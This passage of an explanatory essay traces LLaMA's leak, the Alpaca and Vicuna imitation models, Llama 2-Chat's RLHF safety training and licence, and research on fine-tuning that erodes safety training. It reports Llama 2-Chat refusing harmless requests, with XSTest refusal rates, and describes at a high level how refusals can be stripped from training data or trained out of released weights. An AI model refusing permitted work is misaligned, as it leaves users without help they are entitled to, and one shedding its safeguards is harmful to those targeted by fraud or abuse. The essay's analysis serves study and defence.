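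Parameter counts were poor evidence for this case, since LLaMA was designed to get more out of fewer parameters. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions where guessing scores about 25%, Touvron and colleagues reported 33.6% for GPT-NeoX, 43.9% for GPT-3 and 63.4% for the largest LLaMA. LLaMA was a large jump over the models that had been available for download. Manning's argument from Falcon is better, because Falcon suggests that the leak brought forward by about three months something that was coming anyway.

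Vipul Ved Prakash attacked the senators' list of harms. His company, Together, ran RedPajama, which had recreated LLaMA's training dataset. This was feasible because Meta had used only publicly available text. He had also helped build a widely used anti-spam system, and he said that spammers wouldn't bother with language models because they had much cheaper methods. He compared LLaMA to a programming language, which people can also use to write malicious programs. His point about spam is plausible for bulk messages, but it applies less well to fraud aimed at one person, where writing something the victim will believe takes the most work.

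Others focused on motives. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, called the letter a "nasty gram" that threatened developers without proposing a law. Steven Weber of the University of California, Berkeley, thought Microsoft was working through OpenAI to undermine a competitor, as it had once tried to undermine Linux. They may have been right to be suspicious, but neither reply bears on whether Meta should have released the weights. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter and told staff that Meta was still committed to open science.

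### The irreversibility argument

None of the replies disputed the senators' claim that an open release is permanent. Spelled out, the argument from this claim goes as follows:

1. Once people have copied a model's weights, the developer cannot recall or change the copies.
2. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can patch the model, cut off abusers or shut the service down.
3. Developers do not know everything dangerous that a model can do when they release it.
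4. The harm that a developer could prevent by keeping control is greater than the good that only public weights can do.
5. Therefore, developers should keep the weights on their own servers.

LLaMA is good evidence that nobody can recall weights once they have leaked. Although Meta had a licence to enforce and began sending takedown notices within weeks, the senators could still describe the model in June as available to anyone in the world. The notices probably kept some companies from building products on LLaMA, but the safety concern was not about those companies.

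Patching a hosted model can stop the next fraudster, but it does nothing about the messages that earlier ones have already sent. The senators' own list of ChatGPT's misuses shows that a company with full control of its model can still miss a good deal of abuse.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a newsletter quoted by CyberScoop that nobody knows the full capabilities of these models, so each new release means "rolling the dice" on someone finding a dangerous capability. Defenders of openness agree that the capabilities are unknown, but conclude that more people should be looking for them. When they find a flaw in a model that is already public, however, the fix only helps people who choose to install it, so the discovery mainly benefits the next model.

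This leaves the comparison of harm and benefit, where most of the disagreement lies. A rough way to write it is that the argument succeeds if

p · c · L > B

- p is the chance that people discover a serious danger after the release.
- L is the damage they could then do with the model, beyond what they could already do with other tools.
- c is the share of that damage that the developer could prevent if it still controlled the model.
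- B is the benefit that only public weights bring.

Manning and Prakash argued, in effect, that L was small for LLaMA. The senators thought it was large, but they mostly pointed to harms that other tools could also cause. The evidence available in June 2023 favored Manning and Prakash, because LLaMA could do very little that was new and the benefit to researchers was already visible.

The argument is stronger as a warning about open release in general than as a criticism of this release. L depends on the model, so a developer that keeps publishing stronger models risks a larger L each time. L also shrinks as a model ages. LLaMA's weights are still in circulation, but there is little reason to fear them now that anyone can download a far better model. Irreversibility therefore gives a developer a reason to wait and test before releasing a model, but it doesn't by itself show that the weights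 should stay private for good.

### How Stanford made Alpaca

Meta's researchers had tried a brief round of instruction tuning on the largest LLaMA, which raised its MMLU score from 63.4% to 68.9%, but they left it at one experiment. Ten days after the leak, a group at Stanford University showed how cheaply outsiders could do the same kind of thing. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, described their method:

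1. They took 175 instructions with answers, all written by people for an earlier project called Self-Instruct.
2. They showed examples from this set to text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's instruction-following models, and prompted it to write more instructions like them.
3. They had the model answer the new instructions too, and ended up with 52,000 distinct examples. OpenAI charged them less than $500.
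4. They used supervised fine-tuning to train the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these examples. It took three hours on eight A100 graphics processors, which would cost less than $100 to rent.

Stanford's fine-tuning took 24 processor-hours. Touvron and colleagues put the pretraining of the same LLaMA model at 82,432 hours on the same type of processor, so Stanford added about 0.03% to the computation Meta had already paid for.

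Five of the students who wrote the paper compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003, without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The result surprised them, and they warned that the test was limited in scale and diversity. The prompts came from Self-Instruct's evaluation set, which covers everyday tasks such as writing emails and social media posts. A good chatbot can handle most of these, so the test had little chance of revealing a difference. Taori and colleagues also reported that Alpaca made things up more often than the OpenAI model. When they asked it for the capital of Tanzania, it named Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974.

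The Alpaca team published the data and the training recipe at once but held back the weights while they asked Meta for guidance. They reasoned that the main risk came from revealing how easy the recipe was, and that releasing the data, code and weights after that would add little further risk, because a bad actor could recreate them. This seems right for anyone with some technical skill and $600. The team forbade commercial use because of LLaMA's licence, because OpenAI's terms banned using its models to build competitors, and because they had not designed adequate safety measures.

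The public could also try Alpaca through an online demo. Stanford screened it with OpenAI's content filter and added a statistical watermark so that others could detect its output. The researchers shut the demo down on 21 March, eight days after the launch. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) quoted their reasons as "hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters". The researchers added that the demo had mostly done its job of publicising their work. Hawley and Blumenthal later said, more harshly, that Stanford withdrew Alpaca because of incorrect information and troubling responses. The two accounts overlap, since inadequate filters let troubling responses through.

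Stanford could close the demo, which ran on its own servers, but it could not withdraw the recipe. Anyone who used the recipe to train their own model would have neither the filter nor the watermark. Taori and colleagues had said in advance that people could bypass both measures this way, but hoped that adopting them would still help establish good practice.

### How LMSYS made Vicuna

Vicuna followed at the end of March. Students and academics from several universities built it using data from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), they collected about 70,000 conversations, removed some that were inappropriate or low-quality, and split the long ones into pieces short enough for the model. They then fine-tuned LLaMA on ChatGPT's replies.

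This data had two advantages over Stanford's. Real users had chosen the questions, and many of the conversations ran to several turns, so the model could learn to handle follow-ups. To use the longer text, the Vicuna team raised the amount of text the model could process at once from 512 to 2,048 tokens. Training still took only a day on eight A100 GPUs. The team cut the cost to about $140 for the 7-billion-parameter version and $300 for the 13-billion one by renting spare capacity that the cloud provider could take back at any moment.

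Vicuna's developers used GPT-4 to help write 80 test questions, ten in each of eight categories, and to score pairs of answers, each out of ten. In the comparison with ChatGPT, Vicuna's scores totalled 638 and ChatGPT's totalled 693. The claim that Vicuna had "90%* ChatGPT quality" is based on these totals. The asterisk refers to a note that describes the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific".

The note was fair, because GPT-4's scores were generous. The untuned 13-billion-parameter LLaMA averaged 6.4 out of ten in its comparison with Vicuna, so Vicuna's 92% of ChatGPT's total is less impressive than it sounds. LMSYS also admitted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics, and that Vicuna was weak at mathematics and reasoning.

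LMSYS had done about as much on safety as Stanford. It screened inputs to its online demo with OpenAI's filter, and stated that it had not optimised the model enough to guarantee safety. It released the weights and code for non-commercial use, but had "no plan to release the dataset". Outsiders could therefore talk to Vicuna but could not count the refusals in its training data or see what kinds of request had prompted them.

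### What imitation copied

If $300 of fine-tuning really could produce 90% of ChatGPT's quality, closed companies had little advantage left, and keeping weights private would do little to limit access to their models' capabilities. Many people reached roughly this conclusion in the spring of 2023. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley tested it in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training a series of ChatGPT imitators.

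They started from three base models, a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the two smaller LLaMAs, and varied the amount of imitation data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Most of this data was a broad mixture of ChatGPT's output: about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 answers from a public research dataset and 10,000 exchanges collected from chat servers. For comparison, they also had ChatGPT write a narrow dataset of 6,000 short factual questions with answers, in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark.

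The first results looked as good as Vicuna's. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 new prompts without knowing which model wrote them, and rated the best imitator equal to or better than ChatGPT around 70% of the time. But adding more imitation data soon stopped improving the ratings, and tests with right and wrong answers gave a different picture. These are the scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT got 31%:

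| Base model | Before imitation | After the broad mixture | After the narrow dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| LLaMA 13B | 20% | 15% | 27% |

Broad imitation made the models worse at answering factual questions, while training on those questions alone closed much of the gap. Broad imitation also did not help on MMLU or a coding test. A larger base model did improve the scores, and Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models should work on better base models instead of using imitation as a shortcut.

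The format may explain part of the fall. The benchmark requires an exact short answer, and a model that has learned to chat may give the right one in the middle of a paragraph. Gudibande and colleagues suspected a mismatch of this sort. Format can't explain the whole fall, because ChatGPT also answers conversationally and scored 31%, and it wouldn't explain the lack of any gain on the other tests. The researchers' other caveats included that ChatGPT might have seen the benchmark questions in training, and that they had only used supervised fine-tuning. Using ChatGPT as the judge in preference tuning might have worked better.

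The imitators did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitator 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitator explained a machine learning technique in the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but got every point wrong. Crowd workers without expertise tend to miss such errors, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as theirs, which is another reason to distrust Vicuna's 92% score.

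The Decoder's *Open-source language models are no match for GPT-4 and co, study says* summarised a possible explanation for the errors from John Schulman, an OpenAI researcher. If the example answers contain facts that the base model never learned, training on them can lead it to produce more false statements. The model can't acquire all the missing knowledge from a few thousand examples, but it can learn to answer such questions confidently.

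### Refusals copied from a closed model

Safety behavior also transferred. Gudibande and colleagues ran their imitation models on RealToxicityPrompts, the test that Meta had used on LLaMA, and found that the output became less toxic with more imitation data because the models learned to decline as ChatGPT does. The outsiders had not set out to do any safety training, but their models picked up some of the effects of OpenAI's, along with ChatGPT's lists and summaries.

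It makes sense that refusals would be easier to copy than facts. A model must have learned the relevant history to answer a question about it, whereas refusing only requires it to recognise the kind of request that gets refused and write a few stock phrases, which were probably in its pretraining data.

This result was still weak evidence of safety. RealToxicityPrompts measures whether a model finishes a sentence offensively, not how it responds to requests for help with fraud or weapons. The study also did not test whether the imitation models still refused when a user rephrased a request. They may also have learned OpenAI's limits in common cases but not in rare ones.

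The factual results are mildly reassuring about weapons. Imitation did not give LLaMA specialist knowledge that it lacked, so a chat version was probably little better than the base model at explaining how to make one. But most of the harms that worried the senators were spam, phishing and fraud, which depend on the fluent, convincing prose that imitation teaches well. Ordinary users faced a different problem, since it is easy to put too much trust in a model that sounds like a careful assistant but has less knowledge than one.

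Any protection from the copied refusals also depended on whoever trained the model keeping them in the data. Someone repeating Vicuna's training process could search the conversations for ChatGPT's stock apologies and delete them first. For the same $300, they would get a chat model with ChatGPT's manner but few of its refusals.

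## Llama 2-Chat: an RLHF-tuned model with public weights

Meta used a much more expensive method to train Llama 2-Chat. It paid people to write example answers and compare more than a million pairs of replies, then used this data to train its own refusals into the model. On 18 July 2023, it released the chat weights, the Llama 2 base weights and a long paper on the training. Lambert said it was the first open model to convince him that it was on ChatGPT's level, except at coding. In Meta's comparison on about 4,000 prompts, raters preferred the 70-billion-parameter version to ChatGPT 36% of the time and rated the two equal 31.5% of the time, but the prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks.

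### Example answers

Meta began supervised fine-tuning with public instruction data. Touvron and colleagues found that many of these examples lacked variety and quality, especially for dialogue. They set aside millions of these examples and got better results from 27,540 commissioned from annotation companies. They compared 180 of the commissioned answers with what the tuned model wrote for the same prompts. The model's answers were often just as good, so Meta shifted its annotators' effort from writing answers to comparing them.

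Annotators for Llama 2-Chat had to pass four tests. In one, they graded and ranked answers to 31 questions, and passed only if they agreed with Meta's team on more than 26. This is sensible quality control, but it also means the "human feedback" came from people whose judgement already largely matched Meta's.

### Comparisons and the two reward models

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, chose one and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better than the other. Meta gathered 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last. It added about 166,000 public Anthropic comparisons to its own. Lambert, in Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, estimated that Meta had paid about $8 million for its data.

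Meta collected judgements of helpfulness and safety separately. For safety, annotators tried to provoke a harmful answer and then picked the safer of two answers. In 18% of these pairs only the preferred answer was safe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Meta assumed that people would think the safer answer better and left out any pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, so the data excluded disagreement with that assumption.

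Touvron and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two aims often conflict, and a single model would have had to learn both standards at once. In one test, a full explanation of how a Ponzi scheme works and how the masterminds set it up scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to explain how to cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

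Both models learned from the same kind of ranking loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = −log σ( r_chosen − r_rejected − m )

- r_chosen and r_rejected are the reward model's scores for the answer that the annotator picked and the one they turned down.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
- m is a margin that depends on how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen answer.

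Suppose the chosen answer scores two points more than the other. With no margin, σ(2) is 0.881 and the loss is 0.127. A margin of 1 is subtracted from that lead, so σ(1) is 0.731 and the loss rises to 0.313. Training also pushes the scores apart harder, because the size of the loss's slope, 1 − σ, rises from 0.12 to 0.27. An answer that an annotator has called significantly better therefore needs a larger lead to reach the same loss.

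The margin helped only a little. When Meta tested margins of up to 3 for the clearest preferences on the helpfulness model, accuracy on those pairs rose from 79.1% to 80.7%, while accuracy on the closest pairs slipped from 54.5% to 54.3%. The finished safety model matched annotators' preferences on 64.5% of safety comparisons overall. It matched them on 94.3% of the clearest comparisons but only 55.3% of the closest, little better than chance, though annotators also agreed with one another less on the closest ones.

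### Five rounds of RLHF

Meta trained five versions of Llama 2-Chat, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. It kept collecting comparisons using answers from the latest version, because a reward model trained on an old version's answers scores a new version's answers less accurately.

Each answer received a single score. This was the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety model scored the answer below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers below that threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers fell below it. The tags were therefore important, because a harmful answer to an untagged prompt could easily score above the threshold and earn a high helpfulness score.

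Up to the fourth version of Llama 2-Chat, Meta used only rejection sampling. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and Meta fine-tuned the model on the selected answers. After that, Meta added proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which takes one answer per prompt and adjusts the weights after every batch, so each batch comes from a slightly different model. Touvron and colleagues ran PPO for 200 to 400 steps. Each step took about 330 seconds for the 70-billion-parameter model, so a full run took roughly 18 to 37 hours.

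The third version of Llama 2-Chat was worse at writing rhymes than earlier versions. Meta had trained it only on answers from the second version, and it seems to have lost some of what earlier versions had learned. Meta fixed the problem by training later versions on the best answers from all previous rounds.

Meta ran rejection sampling only on the largest model. It trained the smaller ones on that model's highest-scoring answers, much as LMSYS had trained Vicuna on ChatGPT's answers. Meta then ran PPO on the smaller models too. The smaller chat models therefore learned some of their refusals by imitating the largest one, but Meta, unlike LMSYS, controlled the training of the model being imitated.

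### Safety training

Meta asked annotators to write adversarial prompts that combined a topic, such as crime, self-harm or unqualified medical advice, with a method of attack, such as role play, false premises or misspelling. The annotators also wrote safe answers to these prompts. The model soon wrote more detailed safe answers than the average annotator, so after a few thousand examples Meta switched entirely to comparisons.

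One of the paper's examples resembles the request the senators had tried on LLaMA. When asked for a scam email requesting $10,000, an early version of Llama 2-Chat with only supervised fine-tuning wrote a plea from a robbed traveller. The final version refused and called scam emails unethical.

Meta added a further technique, safety context distillation:

1. Put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of an adversarial prompt.
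2. Have the model answer.
3. Keep the answer only if the safety reward model scores it above the model's original one.
4. Fine-tune the model on the kept answers, paired with the original prompts without the added instruction.

The model then learns to respond as if the instruction were always there. The third step matters because the instruction could make a good answer worse. When someone asked whether the Republican Party's elephant meant that Republicans were fat and lazy, the original answer explained that the symbol came from a Thomas Nast cartoon. With the instruction, the answer became a lecture about stereotypes and left out Nast.

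To find out how much safety data the model needed, Touvron and colleagues trained six versions on amounts ranging from none to all of about 100,000 safety examples, alongside some 900,000 helpfulness examples. Safety scores rose steeply while average helpfulness stayed level. Both scores came from Meta's own reward models, which had learned from the same annotators, so the improvement is less surprising. The sample answers are easier to judge. When asked for jokes for a comedy roast, the version trained without safety data supplied insults. The version trained on a quarter of the safety data objected and then offered some gentle jokes, while the one trained on half only objected.

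### Evidence that the model was safer

More than 350 people took part in Meta's red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. They were employees, contractors and outside vendors, and included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. Meta used their findings in further training and then had them try again. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of prompts that produced a violation fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour.

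This measure is useful because it counts effort. It also shows that a persistent person could still succeed in an afternoon, and someone with the weights can keep trying indefinitely. The testers targeted only English output, though some of their prompts were in other languages. Touvron and colleagues report only that the findings on nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons "were marginal and were mitigated", so readers can't tell what the testers tried.

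Meta then compared its models with others on 1,351 single prompts and 623 longer conversations, all adversarial. Three raters scored each response from 1 (a severe violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful), and the majority decided whether it counted as a violation. Llama 2-Chat's violation rates were comparable to or lower than those of ChatGPT, Falcon, MPT and Vicuna. Falcon did well on single prompts, partly because it wrote only a sentence or two, but did much worse in longer conversations.

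Touvron and colleagues warn that the content standards were "likely to be biased towards the Llama 2-Chat models". This could happen with unqualified advice, where Llama 2-Chat sometimes lost marks for omitting a disclaimer such as "I am not a professional". Meta had trained its model on guidelines that shaped such answers, but the other developers had not trained theirs to follow those guidelines. The comparison is good evidence that Llama 2-Chat learned what Meta wanted, but weaker evidence that it was safer than ChatGPT.

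ToxiGen, an automatic test that depends less on a developer's own rules, measures how often a model writes toxic text about 13 minority groups. The 70-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 24.60% before tuning to 0.01% after it, compared with 0.20% for ChatGPT. Tuning almost eliminated hateful text in response to ordinary prompts. But people who want such text also try adversarial prompts, and Meta acknowledged that benchmarks of this kind may not cover them.

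### Over-refusal

The same training made Llama 2-Chat refuse some harmless requests. Meta measured this with a classifier that detected refusals. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, false refusals were rare even with all the safety data, at about 0.05%. Meta also wrote 210 borderline prompts, which were harmless but contained alarming words. On these, the rate rose from 15% to 27% as the share of safety data increased. The model refused to help make "a bomb drink" for a party, and to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, because it mistook the name for a reference to the drug.

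Users complained within days. Interconnects mentioned refusals to explain how to make spicy mayonnaise or kill a computer process, and called the model "very annoying to use". The problem was not apparent from the average false-refusal rate of 0.05%, because most of Meta's ordinary prompts contained nothing that would trigger a refusal. A programmer who asks every day about killing processes would have been refused much more often.

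Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), working outside Meta, wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones for *XSTest*, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. They ran the largest Llama 2-Chat with and without Meta's original system prompt, which told the model to avoid harmful, unethical or dangerous content. They also tested Mistral 7B Instruct with and without a system prompt. They judged every response by hand, counting it as a partial refusal if the model objected but also answered.

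| Model | Safe questions: full refusal | Safe questions: partial refusal | Unsafe questions: full refusal | Unsafe questions: partial refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 12.5% |
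| Mistral 7B Instruct, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 9% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2-Chat would not explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty or say where the British prime minister's office was. Meta removed the prompt after this and other criticism. Removing it cut full refusals of safe questions by more than half, and the model still fully answered none of the unsafe ones. Some odd refusals remained. The model would now help someone build a weapon in Minecraft, but it refused to help someone beat their partner at checkers.

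These rates don't predict how often an ordinary user would meet a refusal, because Röttger and colleagues chose questions they expected to cause trouble. The rates are more useful for comparing Llama 2-Chat with GPT-4. Without its prompt, Llama 2-Chat fully refused as many unsafe questions as GPT-4, but more than twice as many safe ones. So at least some of Llama 2-Chat's caution made it no safer, although the unsafe questions were blunt and did not include the tricks a determined attacker would use.

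Röttger and colleagues suspected that the model was overreacting to particular words. If "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests during safety training, the model could learn to refuse any request containing it. Lambert thought that Meta might have run RLHF for too long against reward models that were often wrong, which exaggerated whatever behavior they rewarded. These explanations could both be true, though Meta's finding that refusals rose with the amount of safety data fits the first a little better. Checking them would have required the tuning data and the versions of the model from before and after RLHF. Röttger and colleagues noted that they could not easily test theirs because Meta had published no details of the data.

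### What Meta released and what it kept

| Part | Released? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Yes | 7B, 13B and 70B |
| Chat weights | Yes | 7B, 13B and 70B, finished versions only |
| Tuning method | Described in the paper | Loss functions, many settings, data mixes and test results |
| Code | Partly | Code for running the models and examples of safety filters, but no training code |
| 34B models | No | Meta had not had enough time to red-team them |
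| Helpfulness and safety reward models | No | The paper reports their accuracy |
| Example answers and human comparisons | No | The paper gives totals and a few samples |
| Intermediate checkpoints | No | These include the supervised version and the early RLHF rounds |

Meta gave a safety reason only for holding back the 34-billion-parameter models. It was releasing models twice that size, so the delay was not meant to limit capability. Meta evidently regarded red-teaming as a condition of release and was willing to release one size late to meet it. It took more care than it had with LLaMA.

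It is harder to see a safety reason for withholding the reward models. They would have been hard to misuse, and they reflect much of what Meta decided about refusals. Outsiders could have used the safety reward model to score responses to thousands of harmless questions and find where it rated a refusal above an answer. Lambert was annoyed that nobody was publishing a strong reward model for people to examine for problems. The human comparison data is a more difficult case because it includes prompts written to provoke harmful answers, along with some harmful answers. But Anthropic had already published data of the same kind.

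The paper described a method that other companies could follow if they had several million dollars for preference comparisons, but that a university group couldn't afford. Releasing the weights also did not make Meta very transparent overall. Llama 2 came top in Stanford's first Foundation Model Transparency Index with 54%, only six points ahead of GPT-4, as The Decoder reported.

### The licence and the "open source" label

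People had to give their contact details on a form to get the weights, but Meta did not vet them as it had tried to with LLaMA. The licence let people pass on copies, so others could upload the model where no form was needed, as Open Future's *The Mirage of Open-Source AI* (2023) pointed out.

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* grants a free, worldwide right to use, change and redistribute the models. Its acceptable use policy prohibits uses including fraud, malware, spam, harassment and weapons development, and requires licensees to tell their users about any known dangers of their system. If a licensee breaks the agreement, Meta can terminate it and the licensee must then delete the model, but this is unlikely to work against an anonymous fraudster.

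The license's ban on using Llama 2 to improve rival models and its limit of 700 million monthly users both protected Meta's business. Fortune (2023) noted that the limit seemed to shut out some of Meta's social media competitors, such as Snapchat, which had reached 750 million monthly users. Open Future thought the ban would harm research because it stopped people from training other models on Llama 2's output, as Stanford had done with OpenAI's output to make Alpaca.

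Meta nevertheless called the model open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asked it to stop. An open-source licence may not discriminate against people or groups, or against fields of work. The organisation's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* argued that the limit on large companies broke the first rule and the use policy broke the second. It objected to the use policy partly because nobody can foresee every good use of a technology. The policy covers controlled substances and critical infrastructure, where a language model might be useful. Even a requirement to obey the law causes trouble if laws conflict or are unjust.

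The Open Source Initiative was right that Llama 2 was not open source, but a model can fail the Initiative's definition because its licence prohibits fraud. Removing that prohibition would probably have made little difference to deliberate misuse, since the original LLaMA's licence had not stopped anyone willing to ignore it.

### Meta's argument for release

Touvron and colleagues argue that openness makes AI safer because more people can study the models and find and fix problems, and that spreading expertise beyond a few large companies will speed up this work. They add that it spares others the cost and carbon emissions of repeating the pretraining. They acknowledge that some people will misuse the models, and say they tuned the models to avoid subjects such as bioterrorism and cybercrime and to "diminish any capabilities" the models might have in those areas.

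The over-refusal episode counts in Meta's favour, because outsiders found the fault, measured it more thoroughly than Meta had, and got Meta to change its default within months. But they also tested GPT-4 in the same study through OpenAI's API, so this kind of testing did not require public weights. The case for release therefore rests mostly on research that does require them, and Meta weakened that case by withholding the reward models and early checkpoints that would have made such research more informative.

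The base weights are harder to defend on safety grounds than the chat weights. Meta deliberately left toxic text in the pretraining data so that people could also use the models for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and so that safety tuning would need fewer examples. The largest base model scored slightly worse on ToxiGen than the largest LLaMA, at 24.60% against 21.77%. Touvron and colleagues told developers to use the base models only after "significant safety tuning", but published them without any. Lambert asked whether Meta had tested the base models less thoroughly than the chat models, which he found odd because most people would fine-tune from the base models. Meta's paper reports only three automatic safety benchmarks for them, covering truthfulness, toxicity and bias, and its human safety evaluation covers only Llama 2-Chat.

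Anyone who wanted a model without refusals could therefore skip Llama 2-Chat and tune the base model. Open Future reported that critics also noticed immediately that people could retrain the chat model to remove its safety training. Meta's safety work protected most users, who either used the chat model unmodified or were companies that wanted a reasonable starting point for a product. Without that work, they might have had something more like Mistral 7B Instruct. The safety work did much less to prevent the deliberate misuse that had worried the senators.

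### Meta's release policy since Llama 2

Meta kept publishing weights under its own licences, and some of the terms became stricter. The Open Source Initiative complained in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that newer Llama 3 licences kept all the old restrictions and also excluded people in the European Union without explanation. A commenter on its forum made the same complaint about Llama 4 and quoted the licence's clause on multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

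Meta was still releasing open weights in 2026. The extra safety training it gave Muse Spark Open was a change from Llama 2, for which it had offered sample filters and a guide, and left developers to add further protection. Filters are easy to leave out, whereas removing refusals trained into the weights takes some work. The newer policy makes more sense for a downloadable model, provided that the extra training doesn't bring back refusals of harmless requests, such as those about Christmas sweets.

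## Whether safety training lasts after the weights are released

Removing refusals from a model's weights takes little work. In 2023 several research groups cheaply removed Llama 2-Chat's refusals by training the released weights further, as Toh and Jain (2026) recount in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Developers can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Researchers have since looked for protection that survives further training, and have had more success keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model than making its refusals permanent.

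### Why alignment training can be undone

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. Alignment training mainly changes which answers it tends to give, so a model that refuses to explain something may still contain the explanation. Alignment training has only made that answer less likely, and further training can make it likely again without teaching the model anything new.

Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), described what fine-tuning adds as a "wrapper" on top of capabilities that remain underneath. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists more specific explanations from recent research. Safety training may affect little more than the first few words of an answer. It may depend on a small share of the weights, which other training can disturb. And because pretraining uses far more text than alignment training, a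 tuned model may tend to slip back towards its earlier behavior. These explanations are compatible, and all suggest that training a model on something unrelated to safety could damage its safeguards.

Removing safety training is also much cheaper than the original training, for which Meta paid people to judge how Llama 2-Chat should handle risky requests. Someone who wants a model that never refuses doesn't need those judgements.

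### Accidental loss

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning a model on harmless, commonly used data could weaken its safety training, though less than fine-tuning it on harmful data. The harmless data included examples that had been used to turn base models into the assistants Alpaca and Dolly. One of the models tested was the smallest Llama 2-Chat.

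Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how consistent the effect is. They tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on versions of the Alpaca and Dolly data that contained no questions about safety. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, which controls chance details of training, and gave every model 440 unsafe requests. In every case, tuning substantially raised the share of requests that the models fulfilled, but the share also varied with the seed. After four passes through the Dolly data, one copy of the Llama model might fulfil 73% of the requests and another 82%.

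They also tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. This did far less damage, so the main cause seems to be the new content or style of the examples rather than tuning itself.

The size of the effect in this study is hard to interpret because Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned but link to the download pages for the base versions. A base model has little safety training to lose, and learning to follow instructions would by itself make it fulfil more unsafe requests. *SafeGene* (2026) is better evidence because it started from aligned models. Across five model families and four tasks, the average success rate of harmful prompts rose from 32.2% to 39.9% after ordinary tuning. Adding a small set of extra weights, trained to restore safety, lowered it to 28.4% without reducing accuracy on the tasks. The average loss of safety was therefore moderate,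 and developers who look for it have some chance of repairing it.

Specialised models vary widely in safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical tuning made the UltraMedical models safer but made Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe less safe. In *TRIDENT* (2025), several models specialised in law and finance had the worst safety results.

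Researchers disagree about how likely a well-meaning developer is to cause serious harm by fine-tuning a model. An earlier study concluded that people who tune a model for one task were unlikely to make it harmful by accident. *DataRx* (2026) disputes this after testing different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. Higher rates generally gave better accuracy on the task, so a developer who looks only at accuracy has a reason to choose a higher rate.

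### What a developer should retest

Anyone who tunes a released model should test the tuned version against the original, with the same questions and settings. The original developer's results no longer apply. A few findings help with choosing the tests:

- One benchmark is too few. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama model tuned on school mathematics that looked much safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another.
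- One run is also too few, since Fraser and colleagues got noticeably different scores when they repeated the same test on the same model.
- Results should be broken down by subject. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), five open-weight models complied with 14.7% of harmful requests about trafficking and 85.7% of those about surveillance. The subject explained more of the variation than the choice of model did.
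- Someone should read the answers. Fraser and colleagues found that two models could both count as fulfilling a request for hate speech when one had written something essentially harmless and the other something highly toxic. *TRIDENT* describes the opposite problem, in which a model declines to give unethical legal advice and then lists tactics that would help anyway.

The tests should also include harmless questions with alarming words, like those in XSTest. Otherwise, a developer who repairs a model's refusals could make it refuse harmless questions again, a problem that annoyed Llama 2-Chat's users.

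### Reasons to change a model's alignment

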